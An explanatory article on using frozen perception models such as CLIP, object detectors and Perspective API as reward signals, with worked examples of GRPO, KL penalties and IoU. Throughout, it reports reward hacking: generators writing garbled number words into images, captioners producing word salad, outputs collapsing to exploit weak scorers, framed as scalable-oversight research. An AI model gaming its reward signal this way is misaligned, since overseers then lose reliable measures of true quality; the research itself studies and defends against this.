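# Frozen perception models as reward signals for more capable models

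## How a frozen model becomes a reward signal

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from the result of a chess game or the solution to an equation, but no such check exists for whether a picture matches "a photo of a dog left of a bicycle" or whether a reply to an angry message is civil. Developers therefore often take the score from a second AI model, which was trained earlier and whose weights stay fixed while the first model changes. The second model is the *frozen scorer*, and the model in training is the *policy*, whether it produces pictures, text or the movements of a simulated robot. The score is called the *proxy score* because it only stands in for the quality people want.

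Frozen models are commonly used as reward signals. In text-to-image work, according to *DiT-Reward* (2026), the reward typically comes from a separately pretrained image-text model such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and which measures how well a picture matches a sentence. Other tasks use object detectors or toxic-language classifiers. Many of these scorers are smaller or older than the policy, or built for a narrower task, which raises the question of what a model can learn from the scores of a less capable one. Sometimes, though, the scorer is the larger model.

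### The training loop and its objective

In each round of training, the policy generates several outputs, the scorer gives each a number, and an update rule shifts the policy's weights to make higher-scoring outputs more probable. The next round uses the updated policy and the same scorer. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues ran this loop on a simulated humanoid robot in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They stored images of the robot as it moved, regularly ran batches of them through CLIP to score how closely each image matched a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and used those scores, instead of a hand-written rule for kneeling, to update the robot's controller.

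A common rule for updating the policy is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to flow-matching models, a family of image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. GRPO compares each output only with others for the same prompt, by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four images score 0.30, 0.28, 0.26 and 0.24. GRPO turns these scores into roughly 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, and training then favours the first two images over the last two. Scores of 0.273, 0.271, 0.269 and 0.267 would give the same values. A tiny difference in score can therefore affect training as much as a large one, whether it reflects quality or noise. If all four images score the same, every value is zero and the scores give the policy no training signal for that prompt.

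The usual objective has two terms:

J(π) = E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the output that the policy π produces for it, r is the frozen scorer's score, and π₀ is an unchanged copy of the starting model. The goal of training is to maximize J. The first term is the average score over prompts and outputs. The second is the *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving its output distribution away from that of π₀. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the policy's own outputs, and it is zero when the two models have the same output distribution. The coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty counts against the score.

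An output that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start has a log ratio of about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the score. Whether that is a lot depends on the scorer's scale. In *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022) trained a language model of 117 million parameters to rewrite users' prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion, using a score model that they describe as frozen. They multiplied the CLIP score by 20 and set the penalty's coefficient to 0.2. With the raw score, the same coefficient would have kept the policy almost unchanged, because a difference of a few hundredths can separate a poor match from a good one.

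The penalty limits how far the policy can move toward outputs that the scorer wrongly rates highly, but it also slows real improvement because it doesn't measure quality. Liu and colleagues found that with a suitable β, their model kept its image quality but needed longer training to reach the same high reward as without the penalty. The objective has a known exact solution, which is the starting model reweighted in favour of high-scoring outputs.

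### What the common scorers compute

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, an embedding, and CLIP's training on captioned images pulled the embeddings of matching pairs together. The *CLIP score* is the cosine of the angle between the image embedding u and the text embedding v:

CLIP score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means that they are unrelated. The useful range is narrow in practice. Hao and colleagues considered images relevant enough to their prompts at a cosine of about 0.26, and gave no further reward above 0.28. *CLIPScore* (2021) turned the cosine into a metric for image captions. It multiplied the cosine by 2.5 to spread the values more evenly between zero and one, and replaced negative values with zero as a precaution. A cosine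 of 0.28 becomes a CLIPScore of 0.70, so anyone comparing papers has to check which measure each one reports. Both measures reduce the match between a picture and a sentence to one number, so neither shows which word the picture got wrong.

An object detector returns a rectangle around each object it finds, with a label and a confidence value. The standard measure of whether a box is in the right place is *intersection over union*, or IoU, the overlap of two boxes divided by the area they cover together:

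IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Suppose a user requests a cat in a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector finds the cat in a box of the same size, 20 pixels to the right. The boxes overlap by 80 by 100, or 8,000 pixels, and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67. A shift of 33 pixels lowers it to 0.50. At 100 pixels it reaches zero, and larger shifts are not penalized further.

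A reward based on IoU depends on a frozen perception model only if such a model supplies some of the boxes. *From Pixels to Policies* (2026) trains a layout model partly on the IoU between the boxes it proposes and boxes that human designers drew. The layout model outputs its own coordinates, so that part of the reward involves no perception model. The policies in *Think, Plan, Paint* (2026) are image models of 7 and 80 billion parameters. They produce pixels, so a detector must find the objects before any boxes can be compared, and any error in the detector's boxes becomes an error in the reward. One of the five rewards used in training matches detected boxes to requested ones, then combines the share of detected objects that match a request and the share of requests that have a match into a single score.

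Boxes also yield counts and spatial relations. *T2I-R1* (2025), which trained the 7-billion-parameter image model Janus-Pro, used a detector to check whether each named object was present, whether the number of objects matched the prompt, and whether the objects were positioned correctly relative to each other. Liu and colleagues call rewards of this type "verifiable", which is accurate for the rule that compares the boxes with the prompt, but the boxes themselves are only as reliable as the detector.

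The best-known scorer for text is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The API gives each text a score between 0 and 1, which Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* describes as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. A developer who wants civil text can reward the policy with one minus the score.

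A Perspective score of 0.8 does not mean that eight readers in ten would object, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not, a mixture unlike any real stream of comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 241 papers that use or study the service, describes this normalisation. It matters less for training, which depends mostly on the order of the scores, than for studies that call everything above 0.5 toxic. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without version numbers or change logs, so it counts as a frozen scorer only for a training run that no update interrupts. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

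### Gradient, trial and error, or selection

The same scorer can change a policy more or less strongly, depending on how its score is used. The most direct method follows the scorer's gradient. Because CLIP is a neural network, backpropagation can compute how each pixel would have to change to raise the score, then carry that signal through the image generator into its weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and maximised the scores of an aesthetic predictor more than 200 times faster than earlier reinforcement learning had. The pictures improved at first, then collapsed into near-copies of one another that all scored highly. The paper also used the method with a different reward to make adversarial examples, which are images designed to fool a classifier, and this suggests that training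 a generator on a reward is closely related to fooling a classifier.

Reinforcement learning proper uses only the scorer's number, so the scorer can be a black box and the reward can include steps that have no gradient, such as counting boxes or calling a web service. It needs more samples, because the policy has to produce a better output by chance before training can reinforce it. Some researchers suspect that methods that use the scorer's gradient are more prone to *reward hacking*, a rise in the proxy score while true quality stalls or falls. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) repeats that hypothesis but reports reward hacking under reinforcement learning with every scorer tested, so avoiding the gradient is at best a partial protection.

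In *best-of-n* selection, the policy draws n outputs and the developer keeps the one that the scorer rates highest, without changing the policy's weights. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) measured the expected top score for up to 500 images per prompt and found that it grows with the logarithm of n, so going from 10 images to 100 raises the score about as much as going from 1 to 10. Selection is also limited to what the policy already makes, whereas training can reach high-reward samples that the starting model seldom generates, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes. These limits make best-of-n the mildest of these methods, but it can still do harm. When *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) selected images by their scores from CLIP or DINO,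 another pretrained vision model, the chosen images became less varied as the search grew.

### Why developers use frozen scorers

Researchers use frozen models as reward signals mostly for practical reasons. Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP because writing a reward by hand is often infeasible and human feedback is expensive. A pretrained scorer is also fast. *Visual Autoregressive Models* measured CLIPScore at 14 milliseconds and 1.6 gigabytes of graphics memory per image, so a million images take about four hours. LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, needed 15.3 gigabytes and 500 milliseconds per image, or almost six days for a million images. A person who spent ten seconds on each image would need about 2,800 hours. Memory also matters because a standard reinforcement learning method for image generators keeps the reference copy, the policy and the reward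 model loaded at once (*A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, 2025).

The precedent for training a large model with a smaller scorer comes from language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked model outputs. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then used its scores to train versions of GPT-3 by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The largest policy had 175 billion parameters, while the reward models had 6 billion. OpenAI chose the smaller size because it saved a great deal of compute and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

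InstructGPT is only partly comparable to an image generator scored by CLIP, because its reward model had advantages that an off-the-shelf perception model lacks. The reward model came from the same family as the policy and was trained on rankings of outputs much like those it would later score. OpenAI could also collect new comparisons on the latest policy and train a new reward model, and some of its comparison data did come from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

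Using a 6-billion-parameter model to score a 175-billion-parameter model is also a small example of the problem behind *scalable oversight*, the search for ways that people or weaker models can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Frozen scorers help with this research because researchers can measure what happens to the policy, though how far the results apply to human overseers is a separate question.

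### What "weaker" can mean

A scorer can be "weaker" than the model it scores in three ways, and one doesn't imply the others. Parameter count is the easiest to measure, but it is also where the scorer most often turns out not to be weaker. *Visual Autoregressive Models* used the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision to select images from a 2-billion-parameter generator. Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid controller learned to kneel only when it was trained with the largest CLIP model then public, which is far bigger than the controller. *DiT-Reward* derives both scorer and policy from the same image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

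Older training data is a separate limitation. A toxicity classifier trained one year has no examples of the next year's new slurs and coded phrases, so Hartmann and colleagues consider Jigsaw's retraining warranted, though they criticise its secrecy. With images, the policy itself can cause the change, because its outputs may move away from anything in the scorer's training data. *Scorer drift* is the growth in a fixed scorer's error as the outputs it scores change, and it can affect large scorers as well as small ones.

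A scorer's perception can also be narrower because its design or training leaves out something that matters to the task. In the trials a human evaluator checked, the humanoid robot always succeeded at kneeling and doing the splits but never at standing with its arms crossed. Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that CLIP cannot distinguish that pose from ordinary standing. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that was missing from its published documentation and that more parameters would not have removed.

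### How training can go wrong

*Adversarial exploitation* is reward hacking through outputs that the scorer misjudges in the policy's favour. Suppose an image model is trained on CLIP scores for the prompt "a red bicycle on a beach". By chance, one picture has the words RED BICYCLE faintly visible in the sand and scores 0.33, while the others score 0.28. Training reinforces the lettering. After some thousands of rounds, every beach has lettering, the bicycles have lost detail, and the average score is the highest yet. Each of these pictures is a *false accept*, a bad output that the scorer rates as good.

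An *inherited blind spot* requires no such trick. It is a fault that the scorer cannot detect, so training leaves it in place or makes it worse. Suppose an image model draws one hand in ten with six fingers, and its reward comes from a detector that returns the same box, labelled "hand", for five fingers or six. After training, the hands are where the prompts specified, but one in ten still has six fingers because the extra finger never affected the reward. The rate could even rise to one in five if the changes that improved placement also disturbed anatomy.

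A *capability ceiling* is a limit on the policy's true performance at the skill being trained, set by what the scorer can tell apart. Suppose the prompts ask for exact numbers of coins, and the detector reports twelve for any pile of from twelve to twenty. The policy becomes reliable for numbers below twelve. But when the prompt asks for seventeen, pictures of fourteen, seventeen and twenty coins all get the same failing score, so training cannot favor the correct one, even if the policy could easily learn to produce it. The correct picture is a *false reject*, a good output that the scorer rates as bad.

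Small changes in the scorer's error turn one failure into another. If the detector consistently missed a fifth of the coins instead, a policy asked for sixteen would earn full reward by painting twenty, and the ceiling would have become an exploit. Researchers need a measure of quality independent of the scorer to tell these cases apart, because the proxy score can rise in all of them, as well as when the policy really improves.

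## Training runs scored by CLIP and other image-text models

A published picture with a high score and an obvious fault shows that the combination of scorer, policy and training method behind it can produce that fault. It does not show how often this happens, because researchers publish only a handful of pictures, tend to choose striking ones and rarely count the rest. Such reports are also weak evidence about causes, because papers differ in scorer, generator, prompts and length of training all at once, and a single run does not vary any of these separately. Many papers also measure the damage with another model's score, so it matters who or what judged the pictures.

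### The counting exploit

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of their rewards used LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. LLaVA described each generated image, and BERTScore, a measure of text similarity based on word embeddings, compared the description with the prompt. An image received a high reward if its description included most of the prompt's content. BERTScore did not receive the image, so the image affected the reward only through LLaVA's description.

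The starting model had never succeeded on some of the prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". After training with this reward on 45 animals and three activities, its pictures followed the prompts much more closely, even for new activities such as taking an exam. Nearly all the pictures also became cartoon-like, although the prompts didn't ask for that style. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing human chores appear more often in drawings than in photographs in the generator's original training data, or that LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily. If LLaVA is the reason, the change of style was a small adaptation to the scorer.

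When trained on prompts of the form "n animals", Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned to write the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. In an example from Black and colleagues, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles. The model could barely spell, but training still reinforced its garbled lettering.

The evidence is an observation and a figure in an appendix, without a count of how many pictures contained lettering. For their main results, Black and colleagues hand-picked the last version of each model before it began to deteriorate. That is a reasonable way to show what a method can achieve, but it doesn't show how soon or how often a model would deteriorate if nobody stopped the training.

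The scorer failed because of a particular weakness in how it processes images, not because it was smaller than the policy. The paper gives no parameter counts, but the policy, Stable Diffusion 1.4, has about one billion parameters, and the LLaVA models of 2023, used for scoring, had 7 or 13 billion. The scorer was therefore several times larger than the policy.

### Why lettering works

Black and colleagues call the exploit a typographic attack, a term they take from a 2021 study of CLIP's neurons by Goh and colleagues. In a typographic attack, words written in a picture override what the picture shows. For example, if someone sticks a note reading "piano" on a coffee mug, a vulnerable model labels the mug a piano.

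The weakness probably comes from the training data. CLIP was trained on images from the web, many of which contain words that their captions repeat, such as those on book covers, shop signs and packaging. An image encoder that recognizes lettering will match images to captions better, and CLIP's training objective does not distinguish the written name of a thing from the thing itself. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, so it can inherit the weakness. Counting tasks are especially vulnerable because number words such as "six" are short and overlapping objects, such as eight turtles, are hard to count.

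A training loop can produce a typographic attack by accident, as in the invented red bicycle example, whereas an attack on a deployed classifier needs a person to think of it.

In the same appendix, Black and colleagues also report rewarding the generator for pictures that JPEG compresses badly, and it ended up producing noise. File size is an exact measurement and noise really is hard to compress, so the reward contained no perception error. It failed because it did not require the picture to still show an animal. With the turtles, the request was sound but the scorer scored the result wrongly, so only the turtle result is evidence about perception models.

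### Captions trained on CLIP similarity

In image captioning, the policy writes the text and CLIP scores it against a given picture. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) describes a captioner with a six-layer encoder and a six-layer decoder, trained on human captions for 15 epochs and then with a reward for 25 more. Human captions in the standard dataset mention little beyond the most obvious objects, and the hope was that a CLIP reward would favour captions that distinguish one picture from another.

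The table compares four versions of the captioner. CIDEr is an older metric that measures how much a caption's word sequences overlap with those in human-written captions. The last column gives the share of captions for which a search using the caption ranked the right picture first.

| Training signal | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Right picture first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human captions | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
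| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIPScore plus a grammar score | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

CIDEr fell by about nine tenths when CLIPScore was the only reward. Part of that drop comes from correct details that the human captions left out, which CIDEr also penalizes. But the printed captions are plainly garbled. One, for a picture of an airport, starts with rows of parked planes and ends in "motion position area motionn". *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* attributes this to the fact that CLIP was never trained to model language. A second team found the same problem two years later in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024), where captioners trained on CLIP-based rewards repeated words and lost grammatical structure.

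This can happen even if CLIP doesn't score ungrammatical sentences higher for their bad grammar. If grammar barely affects the score, the policy can raise it by replacing articles and prepositions with more words that match the picture. The policy then exploits CLIP's inherited insensitivity to grammar by giving up grammatical quality for a higher score.

In a search test, captions from the captioner trained on CLIPScore found the right picture 42.5% of the time, against 29.5% for captions written by people, but the search engine was itself a CLIP model, so the result mostly shows that the captioner had learned what CLIP responds to. Better evidence comes from a test in which annotators listed the background, objects and relations in 1,000 images. The captioner trained on CLIPScore used 20.8% of the listed background words, and the one trained on CIDEr used 13.1%. This measure favours wordy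 captions because it doesn't penalise surplus words, but it suggests that some of the added detail was real. Human raters judged only the CLIPScore version with the grammar score, and preferred it to the CIDEr-trained captioner by 51.0% to 30.8%.

### Steering a generator with CLIP

A scorer can also steer a generator while it draws, without changing its weights. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, tried this at OpenAI with a text-to-image diffusion model of 3.5 billion parameters. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step. In *CLIP guidance*, each step also pushes the unfinished picture in the direction that raises its match with the caption:

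μ′ = μ + s · Σ · ∇ₓ( f(x) · g(c) )

Here μ and Σ are the mean and variance of the step the generator would have taken without the push, f(x) and g(c) are CLIP's embeddings of the unfinished picture x and the caption c, and s is the strength of the push.

The alternative, *classifier-free guidance*, has no scorer. The generator predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the caption and once without it, and the step exaggerates the difference:

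ε′ = ε(x) + s · ( ε(x|c) − ε(x) )

Human evaluators preferred the pictures from classifier-free guidance, both for realism and for how well they matched the caption. The caption result is more surprising, since CLIP learned to match pictures to captions.

In this case the scorer was smaller than the generator, with a ViT-L image encoder of roughly 300 million parameters. Nichol and colleagues trained it for this purpose on noisy images at the generator's own resolution, so it was neither old nor off the shelf. They consider it an advantage of classifier-free guidance that it relies on what the generator has learned and not on a separate, sometimes smaller, model. That fits the idea of a capability ceiling. But classifier-free guidance also removes the scorer's gradient, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scorer's size, and a CLIP model ten times the size might also have performed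 worse than classifier-free guidance.

Nichol and colleagues also found that CLIP models trained on noisy images guided the generator better than the public ones did. They suspect that half-finished pictures differ too much from the public models' training data. This mismatch resembles scorer drift, but it arises while a single picture is being generated rather than over the course of training.

### Collapse under an aesthetic score

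Clark and colleagues got near-identical pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 when they trained it to score highly on the LAION aesthetic predictor, which is built on CLIP. The predictor passes CLIP's embedding of an image through a small network trained on about 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. It does not use the prompt. The highest-rated images in its training data were mostly artworks, and when Black and colleagues used the same predictor with reinforcement learning, their generator shifted from natural-looking animals to artistic drawings.

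Clark and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse. They applied dropout to the scorer, randomly switching off up to 95% of its units so that the generator could not rely on any particular one, but the pictures still collapsed. Adding a reward for differences between pictures in the same batch produced more variety but overly stylised images. They also tried plain CLIP similarity on the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes". The CLIP score rose, but picture quality fell after many training steps.

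*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of training on CLIP alone for 400 steps. The average CLIP score rose by 7.3%, from 0.29 to about 0.31, while scores from two models of human preference fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. Nearly all of that decline came in the second half of the run. At step 200, the CLIP score had already risen by 3.4%, but the preference scores had fallen by less than 0.1%. Scores from a third model, which measures how well images match their text, rose by 6.2% over the run, so the match with the prompt may really have improved while the images became less attractive. All of these scores come from models, which don't always agree with people. On pairs of images that people had ranked, CLIP picked the preferred image 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and the two preference models did so 73% and 88%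 of the time.

Researchers disagree about what the collapse implies about the scorer. Clark and colleagues take reward hacking as a sign of deficiencies in the reward, and therefore as useful information for designing the next one. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the objective itself causes the collapse. The average score of a set of pictures cannot exceed the score of the best picture, so if one picture scores higher than every other, the only way to reach the maximum average is to produce that picture every time. This holds for any scorer, including a perfect one. It also explains why dropout did not help, since a scorer with dropout still has a highest-scoring picture.

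The proof assumes that nothing restrains the policy and that training reaches the optimum, which real runs don't do. Under those assumptions it seems right, and it means that a loss of variety is not by itself evidence of scorer error. Even a perfect scorer would push the generator toward endless copies of one excellent picture. The proof does not explain why the highest-scoring picture would be a bad one. A picture with lettering over the wrong number of turtles wins only if the scorer makes mistakes. Reports of "reward hacking" in image generators often fail to separate loss of variety from scorer error.

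### Do gradients make exploitation easier?

The hypothesis that following the scorer's gradient encourages a model to exploit the scorer goes back to *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024). The team trained Stable Diffusion 2 in five ways on 1.5 million prompts, using as the scorer ImageReward, an image-text model trained on 137,000 expert comparisons of pictures. People then compared the results on 400 prompts, with five raters for each comparison. DRaFT, the method of Clark and colleagues, and ReFL, an earlier method, both follow the scorer's gradient.

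| Method | Follows scorer's gradient | ImageReward score | Rank with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | no | 0.845 | 1 |
| Training weighted by reward | no | 0.438 | 2 |
| DRaFT | yes | 0.818 | 3 |
| ReFL | yes | 1.290 | 4 |
| RAFT (training on the model's own best pictures) | no | 0.338 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest proxy score but ranked fourth in human preference, a pattern consistent with reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues describe its pictures, and DRaFT's, as over-detailed and full of fine noise. The comparison between DRaFT, a gradient method, and reinforcement learning is more informative because the two reached nearly the same score, yet people preferred the pictures from reinforcement learning.

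There are reasons for caution. The reinforcement learning run also kept the generator's original training objective in the loss to guard against over-optimization, and this may account for some of its advantage. RAFT doesn't use the gradient but still came last, after its training diverged. Zhang and colleagues had also developed the winning method themselves.

A possible mechanism comes from Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*. They compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks on classifiers, in which a change too small to notice swings the output. Their measure of a scorer's *sharpness* is the average drop in score that the worst small change to a picture can cause:

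S = E[ r(x) − min r(x + ε) ], with ‖ε‖ < ρ

Here r is the score, x a generated picture, ε the change and ρ its maximum size. Where the sharpness S is large, tiny changes to the pixels move the score a lot, and the gradient points toward those changes. Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on a preference score called HPSv2 and tracked S during the run. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with the ratings of one independent preference model and at −0.67 with those of another. Two quantities that both drift during training will correlate whatever the cause, so these correlations alone are weak evidence that sharpness lowered the ratings. Kim and Sim got stronger evidence by training on the lowest score in a picture's neighbourhood instead of the score itself, after which the other metrics improved along with HPSv2 instead of falling.

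Optimizing with a scorer's gradient can produce exploits even when nobody trains the generator. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined a method that uses the gradient to adjust the random noise from which an image is generated. When the prompt was for a fly and the aesthetic predictor was the scorer, the method produced a high-scoring image with no fly. The predictor ignores the prompt, so an image could score well without a fly. They consider best-of-n selection harder to exploit because it can only choose among images within the generator's usual range.

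Models have also exploited reward models without using their gradients. Reinforcement learning produced both "sixx ttutttas" and the captioners' word salad, and Hong and colleagues saw it lead the image model Janus-Pro to exploit a CLIP-based preference score. Jena and colleagues regard both reinforcement learning and methods that use the reward model's gradient as vulnerable.

The evidence supports a modest version of the claim. Gradients probably make it easier to find exploits that consist of many small pixel changes, such as fine noise, which a policy would seldom find by chance. Trial and error can find coarser exploits, such as lettering or extra keywords. A proper test would train one generator on one scorer with and without the gradient, under the same restraint, stop both runs at the same score and have people compare the pictures. The table above comes closest to such a test.

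### Newer generators

Much of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and closely related models, which are now old, but the same visual symptoms appear in later models. Jena and colleagues trained the larger SDXL with PickScore, a CLIP model adapted to human preferences, as the reward, and its pictures of an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn lost their variety of pose and background. Kim and Sim show reward hacking in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for image and video generators, lists artifacts and oversaturated colours as typical of late training, when scores are still rising.

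*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that the symptoms depend on the reward. Preference scores lead to recurring styles, colours and templates. Rewards that check a picture's contents against the prompt usually cause more damage, such as missing backgrounds and repeated structures, and this can begin very early in training.

Researchers agree less on the cause. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) also reports collapse and repeated structures, on a simple set of animal prompts, and attributes them to applying the same reward at every denoising step. Ba and colleagues blame weak scorers and the use of a single target score for prompts whose best possible scores differ. Kim and Sim blame sharpness. Each paper proposes a new training method that targets the cause it identifies, and each method seems to help somewhat. This could be because several causes operate together,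 or because almost any restraint on the policy helps.

Whether newer generators also raise their scores by writing text in the image is an open question. Recent reports mostly describe problems with style and artifacts, but most of them involve preference scores, which do little to reward writing a number into a picture. The exploit requires a scorer that responds to text in images and a prompt whose content is easier to write than to draw. Improving the generator removes neither condition, and a model that can spell "six turtles" correctly would find the exploit sooner than Stable Diffusion 1.4 did.

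## Training runs scored by object detectors and text readers

Unlike a CLIP score, an object detector's boxes and the words a text reader recognises let a simple rule check a picture against its prompt item by item. Such rewards should resist the counting exploit, because painting the words "six turtles" does not normally produce six boxes labelled "turtle". But these outputs do not show whether a turtle has two heads or how the letters are shaped.

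### Four rewards for one image generator

Hong and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards. HPS is a CLIP model adapted to human preferences. Grounding DINO is an object detector that searches a picture for objects named in a text. ORM (outcome reward model) is a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The fourth reward combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

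Each run improved mainly on measures similar to its own reward. Training on the detector or on ORM steadily raised that scorer's values, while scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell. Training on HPS raised the preference and aesthetic scores but lowered the measures of whether the picture contained what the prompt asked for. The HPS run's metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training on the mixture gave steadier, more moderate gains. Three broader scores that no run used as a reward (PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward) did not rise consistently in any run.

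Training on HPS produced pictures with vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and adding the detector did not remove the saturation. Training on the detector or ORM produced plain scenes built around the requested objects, with less variety and realism. This is roughly as expected, since a large object on an empty background is easy to detect.

Malformed objects appeared under all four rewards. The published pictures include tennis rackets with impossible shapes, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues describe this as a loophole that the policy exploits, but their evidence fits an inherited blind spot better. A separate score they built for the paper to measure malformed objects did not improve meaningfully during any of these runs. Training therefore did not repair the faults, but this doesn't show that malformed objects earned more reward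 than clean ones.

### Why a tie leaves the fault in place

To test whether the scorers could detect the faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair came from the same prompt, and people had judged one clean and the other malformed. The accuracy in the table counts a tie as half a correct answer.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Clean picture higher | Malformed picture higher | Tie |
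|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |

HPS and Grounding DINO have similar accuracies for different reasons. HPS never gave both pictures in a pair the same score, but its choices were barely distinguishable from chance. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs, and it scored the clean picture higher in 46 of the other 59. The aesthetic score did worse than chance, by a margin that random guessing would produce only about 1% of the time, so training on it may favour malformed pictures.

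A tie matters because GRPO compares pictures only by their scores. Suppose the prompt asks for a bird above a pair of scissors, and the policy generates four pictures. The detector gives 1.0 to the two with the bird above and 0.5 to the two with the bird beside, which GRPO converts to advantages of +1 and −1. If one picture in each pair is malformed, the advantages of the malformed pictures sum to zero, as do those of the clean ones, so training improves the placement but doesn't correct the deformity.

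Now suppose that both well-placed pictures are malformed, perhaps because fusing the bird and the scissors is the easiest way for the policy to put the bird on top. Both pictures still receive +1, so training makes the deformity more common. The reward does not discourage this, because the detector would have given a clean picture with the same placement the same score. Training can therefore make an inherited blind spot worse even if the scorer never rates a malformed picture above a clean one.

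One pair of pictures in the test had almost this prompt. Grounding DINO gave 1.0 to both the clean and the malformed picture of a bird above scissors, and ORM gave 0.0 to both. HPS gave 0.280 to the clean picture and 0.299 to the malformed one. If those two pictures formed a whole group, GRPO would turn this gap of about 0.02 into advantages of −1 for the clean picture and +1 for the malformed one. HPS breaks the detector's ties almost at random, which may be why mixing the two helped so little with malformed objects.

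### Adding a scorer for malformed objects

Hong and colleagues then built ArtifactReward. They give a picture to Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and ask whether it contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They kept the model frozen and improved the wording of the question with an automatic search that used about 200 pictures with known answers.

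ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and tied on two, for an accuracy of 0.80. This figure may be somewhat inflated, because the search tuned the question on pictures of the same kind. Still, a general vision-language model could evidently detect many of these faults when given a suitable question.

The next table gives results on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require world knowledge. For example, a picture for "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should show mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each picture, and the total score weights consistency with the prompt at 70%, realism at 20% and aesthetics at 10%. Hong and colleagues ran the experiment on the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

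| Reward | 1B policy | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B policy | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.278 | – | 0.469 | – |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |

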